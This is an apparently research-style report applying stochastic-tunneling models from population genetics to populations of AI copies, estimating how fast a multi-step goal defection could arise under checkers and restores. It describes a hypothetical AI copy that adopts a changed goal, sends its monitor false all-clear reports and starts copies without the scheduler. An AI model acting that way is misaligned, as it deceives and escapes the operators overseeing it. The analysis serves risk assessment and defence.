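# Stochastic tunneling and goal defection that needs several changes in populations of AI copies

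## The question: many copies, rare changes and a defection that takes several steps

Population genetics studies how inherited variants spread, persist and vanish in populations. One of its older problems concerns adaptations that need several mutations, or inherited changes, together. For instance, a new signal between cells may need a change in the molecule that carries the signal and a matching change in the receptor that binds it, and either change alone does nothing or does harm. Such a combination can arise in a small group of relatives that already carry some of the mutations, while the rest of the population carries none of them. Biologists call this stochastic tunneling. The name goes back to *Stochastic tunnels in evolutionary dynamics* (Iwasa, Michor and Nowak, 2004), which modelled how cancers develop among dividing cells.

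The theory applies to anything that multiplies by copying and passes on its changes, including software. The population here is made up of copies of one AI system that share a goal. Copying is almost exact, so nearly every new copy has the same goal as the copy it came from. A harmful change of goal could still take hold, but only after K separate changes, which give no advantage until all of them are in place. Does the need for several changes protect the population when the number of copy events (each making one new copy from an existing one) is astronomical?

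A simple calculation suggests that it does, but the calculation assumes that all the changes arrive together. Suppose that a billion copies exist, that each produces one new copy an hour while an old one shuts down, and that the harmful change of goal needs three steps, each with a one-in-a-million chance per copy event. The chance that a single copy event brings all three is one in a billion billion. The population makes roughly nine trillion copies a year, so the average wait would exceed a hundred thousand years. But the changes can also arrive one at a time. About a thousand copies with the first change appear every hour, and their copies inherit it and need only two more. How much protection remains depends on what happens to the copies that have some of the changes but not all.

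### A hypothetical defection in three steps

Suppose a company runs many copies of one AI system. Each copy sends reports on its work to a checking program, which shuts down copies whose reports look wrong. A scheduler decides when the company needs another copy and makes it from a running one. Three changes would turn a copy into one that spreads against the company's wishes. Its goal becomes one that more copies of itself would help achieve. Its reporting breaks in a way that sends the checker a routine all-clear. And it becomes able to start more copies without the scheduler.

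A copy with only the changed goal is copied no more often than its neighbours, probably works a little worse, and may reveal the change in its reports. A copy with only the broken report, or only the ability to start copies, still pursues the shared goal and does not exploit the change. This example is hypothetical, and nobody knows whether a real case would take three steps, or one, or ten. A real case would probably also be less tidy. For example, if the ability to start copies brought some gain by itself, that change could spread alone, and K, the number of changes needed before any advantage appears, would be smaller.

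A *lineage* is a copy and all its descendants. A *defection* is a change after which a copy both pursues goals other than the shared ones and has a lineage that can spread. An *intermediate* is a copy with some but not all of the changes needed for defection.

The *fitness* of an organism is the number of offspring it has, and the fitness of an AI copy is the number of further copies it gives rise to. How well the system serves its users matters only where good service leads people to make more copies of it. *Selection* is the steady growth of lineages with higher fitness at the expense of the others. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026), a mathematical model of AI populations under human control, shows that once selection stops favouring alignment, the population moves towards the least aligned type present, but selection cannot produce a missing type unless new variants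 enter the population. The supply of new variants is therefore a separate question from how selection acts on them, and it is the harder one when a variant takes several changes to make.

*Drift* is the chance rise and fall in the size of a lineage. For example, the scheduler may pick one copy as a template twice in a row, while an equally good copy is lost because its machine fails. Every lineage begins with a single copy, and at that size its survival depends more on chance than on any advantage it has. Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, estimate that a single newcomer with a small advantage survives with a probability roughly equal to that advantage, so a mutant that multiplies 10 per cent faster than the rest still dies out about nine times in ten. If the newcomer has no advantage, the chance that its lineage eventually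 makes up the whole population is one in N, where N is the number of individuals in the population. Such a takeover is called *fixation*.

Writers on AI often use "drift" for a gradual change in a system's goals. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a Forethought report, uses the word this way and argues that digital error correction could preserve goals for millions of years. Population geneticists use "drift" for something largely unrelated, and only their sense matters for tunneling.

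### Wright's peaks and valleys

The question of how a population acquires a combination whose parts are useless on their own is much older than the term "tunneling". Sewall Wright, an American geneticist and one of the founders of population genetics, illustrated it with diagrams in a 1932 paper for the Sixth International Congress of Genetics. According to Pigliucci (2008), in *Sewall Wright's adaptive landscapes*, the organiser had feared that biologists would miss the point if Wright gave them only mathematics. Wright began by counting the possible combinations of genes. His most complex diagram showed 32, each a single change away from five others and two changes away from ten. With a realistic number of genes, the combinations outnumber the particles in the universe, and a species can occupy only a minute fraction of them.

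He then drew the field as a contour map in which height stands for fitness. A peak is a combination that every small change makes worse. Selection carries a population up to the nearest peak and keeps it there, even if a higher one lies beyond the next valley. Wright asked how a species could "continually find its way from lower to higher peaks", and he thought that this required "some trial and error mechanism on a grand scale". Biologists who built on his map call a route to an advantage a *fitness valley* if its intermediates are worse than the starting type, and a *fitness plateau* if they are equally good.

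Wright's own solution was that in a species made up of many partly separate groups, drift can push a small group down into a valley, selection then lifts it to a new peak, and migrants from it spread the better combination. In *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997) concluded from the theory and the evidence that this is not an important explanation of adaptation. With one possible exception at the molecular level, they found little evidence that adaptations often consist of changes that are harmful singly and useful together, and no case that required such an explanation.

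Tunneling can move a very large, undivided population of AI copies off its peak without harmful intermediates taking over. Wright's account alone implies that such a population should stay on its peak, because harmful intermediates almost never take over a large population. Weissman and colleagues found that when intermediates are nearly as fit as the starting type, a large population can cross even wide valleys remarkably quickly.

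The scepticism of Coyne and colleagues applies only partly to AI copies. They asked whether valley crossing explains many or most adaptations, and a rare event hardly matters to that question. For an operator of AI copies, one crossing may be enough to do harm. The map itself has also long been criticised. Wright estimated that a true picture of his field would need about 9,000 dimensions, and Pigliucci discusses later work in which the extra dimensions provide ways around a valley that looks closed on paper. Similarly, counting the steps in the three-step example gives only an upper limit on K for the easiest defection, and there may be a path nobody has thought of that is shorter or puts the copies at less of a disadvantage along the way.

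### How the full set can come together

One route is for all the changes to occur in one copy event, as in the calculation above. If the changes are independent, this is so improbable that the other routes nearly always come first. But they may not be independent. *Punctuated mutagenesis promotes multi-step evolutionary adaptation in human cancers* compares a steady mutation rate with bursts that have the same average rate. With bursts, adaptations that need several steps arrived sooner, and a larger share of them arrived by tunneling. The counterpart for an AI system would be a round of further training that changes its goal and its reporting behaviour together. The two changes would then count as one step in K.

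Another possibility is that each intermediate reaches fixation in turn. Copies with the changed goal would spread by drift until the company had no others, then copies that also had the broken report would do the same, and the last change would arise in a population where every copy already had the first two. A larger population does not speed this up, because it produces more new variants but each has a proportionally smaller chance of taking over. If the intermediates are at any real disadvantage, fixation in a large population becomes extremely unlikely. This route would also be hard to miss, since at the halfway point every copy the operator examined would have the wrong goal.

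Stochastic tunneling occurs when the complete combination of changes arises in a lineage whose intermediates never reached fixation. Haeno, Maruvka and colleagues (2013) give nearly the same definition for two changes in *Stochastic Tunneling of Two Mutations in a Population of Cancer Cells*. The intermediates may well be dying out when this happens. In the model of Iwasa and colleagues, a lineage with the first mutation either dies out or takes over, and in both cases it can produce the second mutation along the way. *Metastable Evolutionary Dynamics* describes small, short-lived family trees in the valley, each started by a mutant offspring of an individual on the peak. Most of these trees die out, but a few last longer by luck and have a disproportionate effect.

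The chance that a lineage produces the next change depends on its *cumulative size*, its size summed over all generations, because every member in every generation is another opportunity for that change. A lineage of five copies that lasts three generations has fifteen opportunities. One that stays around a thousand copies for a thousand generations has a million, so at a rate of one in a million per copy event it will produce the next change once on average. In a population of a billion copies, that lineage would stay at about a millionth of the total, and an operator who sampled copies at random might miss it.

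*Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) points out that after an intermediate reaches fixation, the next type only has to be fitter than that intermediate, whereas in tunneling it has to be fitter than the original type, which still surrounds it. A defector that tunnels must therefore spread faster than unaltered copies do. *Evolutionary dynamics under phenotypic uncertainty* uses "stochastic tunneling" more narrowly, only for two mutations that arise in a single generation. That is close to the one-event route described above and far rarer than the process Iwasa and colleagues had in mind.

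### From organisms to AI copies

Five quantities do most of the work in these models, and each has a counterpart among AI copies.

| Symbol | Among organisms | Among AI copies | In the three-step example |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, population size | Individuals alive at one time | Copies that exist at one time | All the company's running copies |
| μ, per-step rate | Rate at which an individual produces offspring with the next mutation | Chance per copy event that the next needed change occurs | Chance that a new copy of a goal-changed copy also has a broken report |
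| δ, cost | Loss of fitness in individuals with part of the set | Rate at which intermediates lose ground, through poorer copying or through detection and removal | Shutdowns by the checker, and fewer copies because of worse work |
| s, advantage | Gain in fitness from the full set | Extra rate of copying of the complete defector | Copies started without the scheduler |
| K, number of steps | Mutations needed before any benefit | Changes needed before any advantage | Three |

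Some rows of the table translate to software less exactly than others. For software, μ should include more than file-copying errors. A running copy may also change through further training or through notes that it stores, and any such change that its descendants inherit is a mutation. The advantage s may also be much larger than biologists usually assume. Weissman and colleagues assume a gain that is substantial but well below a doubling of the growth rate, while a program that can start copies at will might multiply many times faster than its neighbours, and drift would then seldom eliminate it. The total number of copy events, C, follows from N and time. In a population of constant size, each copy has on average one successor per generation, so a billion copies make about a trillion copy events in a thousand generations.

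The parameter δ combines two disadvantages that an operator would keep apart: working badly and being caught by the checker. In the model of Weissman and colleagues, every intermediate dies at rate 1 per generation and splits in two at rate 1 minus δ, and the fate of its lineage depends on the gap between these rates. If the scheduler makes one per cent fewer copies of an intermediate because it works badly, the gap is one per cent. If the intermediate works perfectly but the checker finds and removes an extra one in a hundred each generation, the gap is again about one per cent, and the lineage shrinks at nearly the same pace. An intermediate with both disadvantages has a δ of about two per cent.

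This holds as long as the checker deals with copies one at a time, because the model treats the members of a lineage as independent. A checker that found one altered copy, identified the fault and removed every copy that shared it would break that assumption. A single detection could then end the whole lineage, however large it had grown. Such a checker would protect considerably better than one that removed copies individually at the same detection rate, and a single value of δ does not capture the difference.

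The models also assume that copying happens without recombination, the mixing of genes from two parents, so all K changes have to accumulate along a single line of descent. Recombination could combine a changed goal from one lineage with a broken report from another, but it can also break up a combination that has already formed. For AI copies, the assumption is reasonable where each new copy comes from exactly one existing copy and takes nothing from the others. It fails where developers merge several models into one, or where copies read and keep each other's notes. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats training data, elements of architecture and fine-tuning objectives as genetic information that populations of AI models share. Such sharing could bring changes together faster than the models without recombination allow.

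An operator can also carry out a *restore*, replacing running copies with fresh ones from a trusted original, which has no equivalent in biological populations. A restore that replaces every running copy ends all intermediate lineages, whatever their size, so if restores happen every T generations, no lineage has more than T generations to collect its changes. If every new copy is made directly from the original, changes cannot accumulate from copy to copy, and only the one-event route remains. A restore does not remove a change that has already entered the original.

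## Theory: the rate at which two-step changes arise

The simplest case of tunneling has two steps. Per copy event, an unaltered copy produces one with the first change with probability μ₀, and an intermediate, which has only the first change, produces one with both changes with probability μ₁. Intermediates have a disadvantage δ, and copies with both changes have an advantage s.

### Origins of the theory

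In *Fitness-valley crossing in subdivided asexual populations*, McLaren (2016) credits Gillespie with the first analysis of tunneling through strongly harmful intermediates, in 1984. Kimura followed in 1985 with the case in which the first mutation is harmful and the second only repairs the harm, so the pair spreads by drift. Gillespie also pointed out in 1984 that selection can effectively search only the sequences one mutation away from the current one, as H. Allen Orr explains it. Later work showed that this range grows with population size.

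The next steps came from cancer research, where some tumours begin only after a cell has lost both copies of a protective gene. Durrett and Moseley (2015), in *Spatial Moran Models I. Stochastic Tunneling in the Neutral Case*, trace the basic formula for neutral intermediates to *The role of chromosomal instability in tumor initiation* by Nowak, Komarova and colleagues (2002). *Mutation-selection networks of cancer initiation* by Komarova and colleagues (2003) described a cell population that is uniform most of the time and occasionally passes from one uniform state to another through "stochastic tunnels". McLaren credits this paper with the term, although the usual reference for it is a 2004 paper by Iwasa and colleagues.

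*Rapid Evolutionary Escape by Large Populations from Local Fitness Peaks Is Likely in Nature* (Weinreich and Chao, 2005) covers strongly harmful intermediates in small and large populations. In 2008, Durrett and Schmidt covered neutral intermediates in small and medium-sized populations, and used such results to argue against Michael Behe's arguments for intelligent design. In 2009, Weissman and colleagues combined these cases into one account that allows any number of steps and any fitness disadvantage in the intermediates. McLaren calls this account the most complete.

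### The chance that one intermediate succeeds

A neutral intermediate is one that the scheduler copies as often as its neighbours and the checker does not detect. Its lineage grows and shrinks by chance alone. Each member leaves one successor on average, so the average lineage size, counting extinct lineages, stays at one. Most lineages vanish within a few generations, so the few survivors must be large. About one lineage in T still exists after T generations, and it then has about T members. For example, about one in a thousand lasts a thousand generations and by then numbers about a thousand copies.

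A lineage that climbs to T members in T generations and shrinks to nothing over roughly another T has a cumulative size of about T × T, or T². Each unit of that size brings a chance μ₁ of a copy with both changes, which survives drift with a probability of about s, so it adds a chance of μ₁s that a lasting defector appears. A lineage will probably produce one if its cumulative size reaches 1/(μ₁s), which happens if it lasts about 1/√(μ₁s) generations. The chance that it lasts that long is √(μ₁s). This is also, to a good approximation, the chance p that a single neutral intermediate leads to a lasting defector:

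p ≈ √(μ₁s).

With μ₁ = 10⁻⁸ and s = 0.1, the product μ₁s is one in a billion and its square root is about one in 32,000. A successful lineage typically grows to about 32,000 copies and lasts about 32,000 generations. An ordinary lineage dies almost at once and has only about a one-in-a-billion chance of succeeding.

Short lineages are far more numerous than long ones but produce fewer defections in total. A lineage lasts about T generations with probability 1/T and, if it does, succeeds with probability μ₁sT², so lineages of that length contribute μ₁sT. This contribution grows with T until success becomes nearly certain, so most defections by this route start in lineages that happen to survive unusually long.

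Weissman and colleagues also give a shorter derivation that includes the cost. Consider the first thing that happens to an intermediate: it dies, it splits into two intermediates, or it produces a copy with both changes. In the first case the chance of success falls to zero. In the second there are two intermediates, each with the original chance p. In the third the chance is s. The value of p before the event must equal the average over these outcomes, each weighted by how often it comes first. When μ₁s is small and δ well below one, this condition reduces to

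p² + δp = μ₁s.

If δ is zero, the solution is √(μ₁s), as before. If δ is much larger than p, the first term hardly matters and p ≈ μ₁s/δ. For any δ in between,

p = (−δ + √(δ² + 4μ₁s)) / 2.

### The cost that makes a difference

The changeover between the two approximations is at δ = 2√(μ₁s). In the example this is about 6 in 100,000 per generation, and at that value of δ, p is 41 per cent of its neutral value. A checker that removes an extra one in a million intermediates each generation lowers p by less than 2 per cent. Removing an extra one in ten thousand cuts p to about 29 per cent of the neutral value, and removing an extra one in a hundred cuts it to about 1/300 of the neutral value.

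A very small fitness disadvantage δ has almost no effect because chance outweighs it while a lineage is small. Over n generations, a lineage of about n copies typically gains or loses about n copies by chance. The disadvantage removes about δn copies per generation, or δn² over n generations. These amounts are equal when n is 1/δ. A lineage smaller than that behaves almost as if it had no disadvantage, and a lineage almost never grows much larger. A successful lineage needs to reach only about 1/√(μ₁s) copies, so if 1/δ is larger than this, the defector has usually appeared before the disadvantage has much effect.

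If the selective disadvantage δ is above the threshold, a lineage rarely grows much beyond 1/δ copies. It reaches that size with a probability of about δ, and its cumulative size is then about 1/δ². Multiplying these two values by μ₁s gives μ₁s/δ again. With δ = 0.01, about one lineage in a hundred reaches a hundred copies, its cumulative size is about ten thousand, and p is about one in ten million.

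This threshold differs from the usual test of whether a mutation is neutral. Population geneticists treat a harmful mutation as effectively neutral when N times δ is below one, because it then reaches fixation about as often as a harmless one. In a population of ten million copies, an intermediate with a fitness disadvantage of one in a million is not effectively neutral, since N times δ is 10. It takes over the population about two thousand times less often than a harmless one would, but its chance of producing a defector by tunneling is almost the same. An operator who relied on the usual test would conclude that selection was keeping the altered copies in check, even though selection would make their fixation rare while barely reducing the chance of tunneling.

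The threshold is higher when the complete defector would be more successful, so a checker has to remove intermediates faster to have any effect. For a defector that multiplies many times faster than its neighbours, s in these formulas stands for its chance of surviving the first few generations, which cannot exceed one. With μ₁ unchanged, the threshold then rises from about 6 to about 20 in 100,000. Weissman and colleagues add that the neutral result also holds for intermediates with an advantage below √(μ₁s).

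### The wait in a population of ten million

New intermediates appear at a rate of Nμ₀ per generation, and each succeeds with probability p, so the average wait for the first successful one is 1/(Nμ₀p) generations. In a population of 10⁷ copies with both rates at 10⁻⁸, a new intermediate appears about once in ten generations. The table gives the wait for s = 0.1 and three values of the cost. Its last column compares each wait with the wait for a defection that needs only the first change, which takes about a hundred generations.

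| Cost δ of the intermediate | Chance p that one intermediate succeeds | Average wait (generations) | Wait compared with a one-step defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 3,000 times longer |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁸ | a million times longer |
| 1 | 10⁻⁹ | 10¹⁰ | a hundred million times longer |

If each copy makes one successor an hour, these waits are about 36 years, 11,000 years and 1.1 million years. The second step has a rate of one in a hundred million in every row. Requiring this step makes defection a hundred million times rarer only when intermediates are at the greatest possible disadvantage. When they have no disadvantage, it makes defection only about 3,000 times rarer.

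The last row equals the wait for both changes to arrive in one copy event. The population produces the pair at a rate of Nμ₀μ₁ per generation and the pair survives with probability s, which again gives 10¹⁰ generations. The two waits are equal because an intermediate with δ = 1 never produces another intermediate. In the model it lives for one generation on average, so its cumulative size is one and it has a single chance at the second change. *Deterministic and stochastic regimes of asexual evolution on rugged fitness landscapes* gives a similar estimate for populations stuck on a peak among poor neighbours, where tunneling takes about as long as a double mutation. For its parameters the simple estimate is about 1,000 generations. Allowing for the limited advantage of the next peak raises it to about 3,000, somewhat more than the time observed.

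The full calculation includes two more delays. A successful neutral lineage drifts for about 0.7/√(μ₁s) generations, here about 22,000, before the second change arises. The defector's lineage then takes roughly 0.6/s generations, about six, to become secure. Both delays are short compared with the main wait as long as Nμ₀ is well below one.

On average, a neutral two-step defection needs 1/(μ₀p) copy events in total, about three trillion in the example. Population size and time affect the main wait only through their product, so fifty million copies produce that many events in a fifth of the time ten million take.

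Durrett and Moseley state the neutral result as a theorem about the whole distribution of waiting times. They count the wait for the first copy with both changes, whether or not it survives, so s does not appear in the result. The theorem holds when N is much larger than 1/√μ₁ and much smaller than 1/μ₀. The lower limit ensures that the successful lineage is still a small part of the population when the second change arrives. The upper limit ensures that the time this lineage spends drifting is short compared with the wait for it to appear. Within these limits the wait is exponentially distributed, so the expected remaining wait is the same however long the population has gone without a defection.

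For short periods the exponential rule overstates the chance of a two-step defection, because a lucky lineage needs time to grow. By generation t, the intermediates have a combined cumulative size of Nμ₀t²/2 on average, so the chance that they have produced a lasting defector is at most about Nμ₀μ₁st²/2. In the example, the exponential rule gives a chance of about 1 per cent for the first 3,000 generations, while the more careful estimate is about 0.05 per cent. Frequent restores therefore reduce the risk, an effect that the average wait does not show. Halving the interval between restores cuts the chance of a two-step defection to about a quarter within each interval and to about half over any long period, provided the intermediates are close to neutral and the interval is much shorter than 1/√(μ₁s) generations.

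### How population size changes the wait

The formula 1/(Nμ₀p) applies only over a middle range of population sizes. In the example, a neutral lineage in a population below about 32,000 copies would fill the whole population before growing to 1/√(μ₁s) copies, so the second change usually arises only after the first has reached fixation. Population size does not affect how often neutral changes reach fixation, so the wait for the first step is 1/μ₀ generations. *The pace of evolution across fitness valleys* (2010) gives the same result for a neutral step. The second step adds 1/(Nμ₁s) generations, which is usually much less. With these rates, the total is about 10⁸ generations for a company running either a thousand or ten thousand copies.

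According to a rule of thumb in *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes*, harmful intermediates stop reaching fixation easily once N times the cost is about one, which means 100 copies if the cost is 0.01. Weissman and colleagues put the start of tunneling higher, at about (1/δ) × ln(δ²/(μ₁s)), or 1,150 copies. Between these two sizes, the intermediate already has difficulty reaching fixation, but tunneling is harder still because the second change is so rare.

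Their formulas imply that, with this cost, the wait is longest near the population size at which the two routes are equally likely. The wait is about 2 × 10⁸ generations at a hundred copies, several hundred billion at 1,150, and back down to 10⁸ at ten million. A medium-sized population is thus much safer than a small one, in which drift can carry harmful copies to fixation, or a very large one, which produces enough intermediates for tunneling.

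Once N exceeds 1/μ₀, at least one new intermediate appears per generation on average, and the population nearly always contains some. The size of any single lineage matters less because many drift at the same time, which makes their total fairly predictable. If intermediates are neutral, their number grows as Nμ₀t. Summed over generations up to t, that number is Nμ₀t²/2, and the average wait for a successful defector is √(π/(2Nμ₀μ₁s)) generations. The wait is a tenth as long in a population a hundred times larger. If intermediates have a substantial fitness disadvantage δ, their number levels off at Nμ₀/δ, where losses balance new arrivals, and the wait is δ/(Nμ₀μ₁s), the same expression as for smaller populations. With a billion copies and a disadvantage of 0.01, about a thousand intermediates exist at any time.

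In this range the threshold cost also rises with the square root of N. It is about √(πNμ₀μ₁s/2), or roughly 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ for a billion copies and 4 × 10⁻³ for a trillion. If an operator adds copies without improving the checker, a removal rate that used to work well could therefore stop making much difference.

In even larger populations, several lineages with both changes arise almost at once, and their total number also becomes predictable. In the example, this fully deterministic range begins at about 6 × 10¹⁴ copies, both for neutral intermediates and for those with a fitness disadvantage of 0.01, because the threshold disadvantage at that size is about 0.1. The derivation by Weissman and colleagues gives a wait of (1/s) × ln((s + δ)/(Nμ₀μ₁)) generations, though the printed formula omits the factor 1/s. For large enough N the result is negative, which only means that the defectors soon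 outnumber what a single lineage growing from the first generation could have produced. At 10¹⁶ copies, one copy event per generation produces both changes together, and needing two steps causes hardly any delay.

The next table applies these results to the same rates and advantage as before.

| Number of copies | Usual route | Wait with neutral intermediates (generations) | Wait with δ = 0.01 (generations) |
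|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Fixation in turn | 10⁸ | 2 × 10⁸ |
| 1,000 | Fixation in turn | 10⁸ | 2 × 10¹¹ |
| 10⁷ | Tunneling | 3 × 10⁵ | 10⁸ |
| 10⁹ | Tunneling, intermediates always present | 13,000 | 10⁶ |
| 10¹² | Tunneling, intermediates always present | 400 | 1,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | Fully deterministic | A few | A few |

At ten million copies, a fitness disadvantage of 0.01 in the intermediates makes the wait for a two-step change about three hundred times longer than it would be with neutral intermediates. The factor is about eighty at a billion copies and between two and three at a trillion, where the wait is so short that selection would hardly have time to act against an intermediate lineage.

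### Simulations of the two-step case

Weissman and colleagues checked their formulas against simulations that followed every individual in steps of a hundredth of a generation. In each step, each individual could divide, mutate or die, at rates set by its fitness, and the program then brought the population back to its fixed size. A run ended when every individual had both mutations. They recorded the last moment at which no individual had both, which is when the successful double mutant appeared. Each data point is the average of 500 runs.

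The simulations all used s = 0.1, and each series varied one quantity. Two series varied the population size, one with a fitness disadvantage of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the first mutation, far below the threshold, and the other with a disadvantage of 7 × 10⁻³, about eleven times the threshold. The other two kept the population at 100,000 and varied either this disadvantage or the rate of the second mutation. Theory and simulation agreed closely across the transitions from fixation to tunneling and from neutral to harmful intermediates. The formulas also remained accurate when the first mutation was slightly beneficial.

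The clearest discrepancy came where Nμ₀ is about one, between ordinary tunneling and the range in which intermediates are always present. There the neutral formulas were accurate only to about 30 per cent. Weissman and colleagues suggest that chance fluctuations in the number of intermediates and competition between lineages both matter there, while each formula accounts for only one of them. This error is small when the rates themselves may be uncertain by factors of ten or more.

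These simulations used mutation rates between about 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, since rarer mutations would take far longer to simulate. They also assume, as the theory does, a constant population size, a single order of mutations, no reversals and no rival adaptations. Their agreement with the theory therefore supports the mathematics but provides little evidence about whether a real population meets those conditions. Haeno and colleagues extended the two-step theory to large mutation rates and a range of fitness values.

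### Alternative second changes and divided populations

The formulas assume one particular first change and one particular second change. If the two can occur in either order, with the same rates and fitness effects, the average wait is halved. A more important case is a first change that many different second changes could complete. Suppose a copy has a changed goal, and any of a hundred different faults in reporting would let it spread. If the changed goal alone puts the copy at a disadvantage, defection becomes a hundred times more frequent than with one such fault. If the changed goal alone is neutral, Weissman and colleagues find an increase of only √100, or ten times. This is because a neutral lineage then needs to reach only about a tenth of the size to succeed, and its chance of reaching a given size is inversely proportional to that size. Nobody can list all the second changes that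 would complete a defection in a real AI system, so an estimate based on one known path will tend to overestimate the wait.

The formulas also assume that every copy competes equally with every other. Real populations are often divided into groups, and AI copies might be too, if an operator replaces a failed copy with a new one made from the same server cluster. McLaren studied how such groups affect the two-step wait. When an altered lineage is concentrated in one group, its members compete mostly with each other, so unaltered copies replace them less often. If the groups are small and exchange few members, the lineage can take over a whole group and persist there much longer than it could in a mixed population, which gives it more chances at the second change. The human colon has about ten million crypts, each with about five stem cells that could develop into cancer, so an altered cell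 line can fill a crypt fairly easily.

The gain depends on how the groups connect. Durrett and Moseley analysed the neutral case for cells on a grid, where each new cell replaces a neighbour. In three dimensions the wait has the same order of magnitude as in a mixed population, and in two dimensions it is somewhat shorter. If the cells form a single line, as in the mammary ducts, an altered colony can grow or shrink only at its two ends, so it lasts much longer. By their formula, with μ₁ at 10⁻⁸, an intermediate is about fifteen times more likely to produce the second change on a line than in a mixed population.

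McLaren also found limits to the effect. Division shortens the wait only a little in very large populations, and in extremely divided ones the defector spreads slowly from group to group. Division also changes the chance of a very early crossing less than it changes the average wait.

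## Theory: what each further step adds

A defection that needs K changes passes through K − 1 kinds of intermediate, each with its own cost and its own rate of producing the next. Here μₖ is the chance, per copy event, that a copy with k changes produces one with k + 1, δₖ is the cost to copies with k changes, and pₖ is the chance that a single copy with k changes leads to a lasting defector. In a population of moderate size the average wait is still 1/(Nμ₀p₁) generations, so the main task is to find p₁.

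### Working back from the last step

Weissman and colleagues start at the end. A complete defector survives drift with a probability of about s. A copy that lacks only the last change is in the same position as the intermediate of a two-step defection, so the equation for that case gives its chance of success. A copy that lacks two changes is in the same position again, except that the copies it needs to produce succeed with this smaller chance instead of s. Every stage therefore obeys

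pₖ² + δₖpₖ = μₖpₖ₊₁,

and anyone who knows the rates and costs can solve it stage by stage back to p₁.

As with two steps, the cost at a stage hardly matters if it is far below 2√(μₖpₖ₊₁), and it dominates if it is far above. If no cost matters, the chance at each stage is the square root of the rate times the chance at the next stage. For three steps this gives p₁ ≈ √(μ₁√(μ₂s)), and for K steps

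p₁ ≈ s^(1/2^(K−1)) · ∏ μⱼ^(1/2^j).

If every intermediate has a substantial cost,

p₁ ≈ s · ∏ (μⱼ/δⱼ).

The sign ∏ multiplies the terms for all j from 1 to K − 1.

The next table applies the equation with the same values as the two-step example, μ = 10⁻⁸ at every step and s = 0.1. The results were calculated for this report, not taken from the papers.

| Steps K | p₁ with no cost | p₁ with a cost of 10⁻⁶ at every stage | p₁ with a cost of 0.1 at every stage |
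|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 4 | 8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²² |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 10⁻²⁹ |

With a cost of 0.1, each further step multiplies the chance of success by μ/δ, here one in ten million, no matter how many steps there already are. With no cost, the third step makes success 56 times rarer, the fourth about 7 times and the fifth less than 3 times. A sixth would cut the chance by less than half. When all the rates are equal, the neutral formula becomes p₁ ≈ μ · (s/μ)^(1/2^(K−1)). The exponent halves with every step, so p₁ settles near μ and goes no lower. Unseen steps therefore add little protection after the first few, even if there are dozens.

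Intermediates count as "unseen" only if checkers remove almost none of them. An extra loss of one intermediate in a million per generation barely affects a two-step defection, but it makes a five-step defection about 1,100 times less likely. Weissman and colleagues note that in longer sequences the intermediates must be closer to neutral for the neutral formula to hold. Lineages in longer sequences must last much longer, so a tiny disadvantage has more time to shrink them. A checker that barely affects short defections may therefore work well against long ones.

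### Why unseen steps cost so little

Schweinsberg (2008), in *The waiting time for m mutations*, independently derives the same square roots and explains them with a counting argument. His model has neutral intermediates and equal mutation rates, and it stops when the first individual with all the mutations appears, so the result does not depend on s.

Suppose that a million copies each acquire the first change independently. Most of their lineages die out almost immediately, but the largest reaches a cumulative size of about a million squared, or 10¹², and accounts for much of the total. At a rate of 10⁻⁸ per copy, this lineage produces about 10,000 copies with the second change. The largest lineage descended from those 10,000 reaches a cumulative size of about 10,000 squared, or 10⁸, which is enough to produce about one copy with the third change. A million copies with the first change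 are therefore enough for three steps, even though the second and third changes are so rare. At each stage, the squaring offsets much of the rarity of the next change, and it offsets more when more copies start with the first change.

When the intermediates are neutral, the last steps also matter least, because the formula takes the square root of μ₁, the fourth root of μ₂, the eighth root of μ₃ and so on. In a five-step defection, making the last change a million times rarer lowers p₁ by a factor of only 2.4, and a tenfold larger final advantage raises it by 15 per cent. Weissman and colleagues explain that a first lineage lucky enough to get far will probably be enormous, and so will probably contain a few descendants with many changes. When every intermediate is at a disadvantage, the successful lineages stay small, each stage needs separate luck, and changing the last rate affects p₁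 as much as the same change in the first.

The stage at which a cost falls matters for the same reason. Suppose there are three steps and only one of the two intermediates has a cost, of 0.1. If copies with one change bear it, p₁ is about 3 × 10⁻¹². If copies with two changes bear it, p₁ is about 10⁻⁸, some 3,000 times higher, because when the first stage has no cost, p₁ scales with the square root of the chance of completing the later steps. Detecting copies early in the sequence therefore reduces the risk far more than detecting them late.

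The models treat mutation differently, which matters for long sequences of changes. Weissman and colleagues treat changed copies as additional to ordinary copying, whereas in Schweinsberg's model a mutation turns an existing individual into the next type, so its lineage loses a member. AI copies are closer to Schweinsberg's case, because a new copy with the next change takes the place of one without it. The loss acts as a selective disadvantage of μ. It lowers p₁ by about a fifth at five steps, and at ten steps p₁ is about a quarter of μ, where the neutral formula gives μ.

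Weissman and colleagues also simulated three-step crossings, again with s = 0.1, varying the population size, the rate of the last mutation and the cost of the second intermediate. The theory matched the results across regimes, apart from small jumps where the formulas for neighbouring regimes do not quite meet. They did not simulate four or more steps. For longer neutral sequences, the support comes from Schweinsberg's proof, which covers any fixed number of steps in the limit of large populations and small mutation rates.

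### How many copies and how much time the neutral result needs

The neutral formula assumes that a lineage can grow to about 1/p₁ copies and still be a small part of the population. Drifting to that size takes time, and a successful first lineage lasts about 0.7/p₁ generations before the next successful change arises in it. In the example, three unseen steps need a population above 1.8 million copies and about 1.2 million generations of drift, which is 140 years if each copy makes one successor an hour. Five unseen steps need more than 37 million copies and about 25 million generations, or 2,900 years at the same rate.

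In smaller populations, some of the changes reach fixation first and the rest arrive by tunneling. The threshold for each kind of intermediate is 1/pₖ copies. In a population larger than this, a lineage with k changes will probably produce its successful successor before it can take over, while in a smaller one drift carries the k changes to fixation. Each neutral fixation adds 1/μ generations, as in the two-step case. The next table gives the resulting waits for five unseen steps.

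| Number of copies | Changes that reach fixation before the rest arrive | Average wait (generations) |
|---|---|---|
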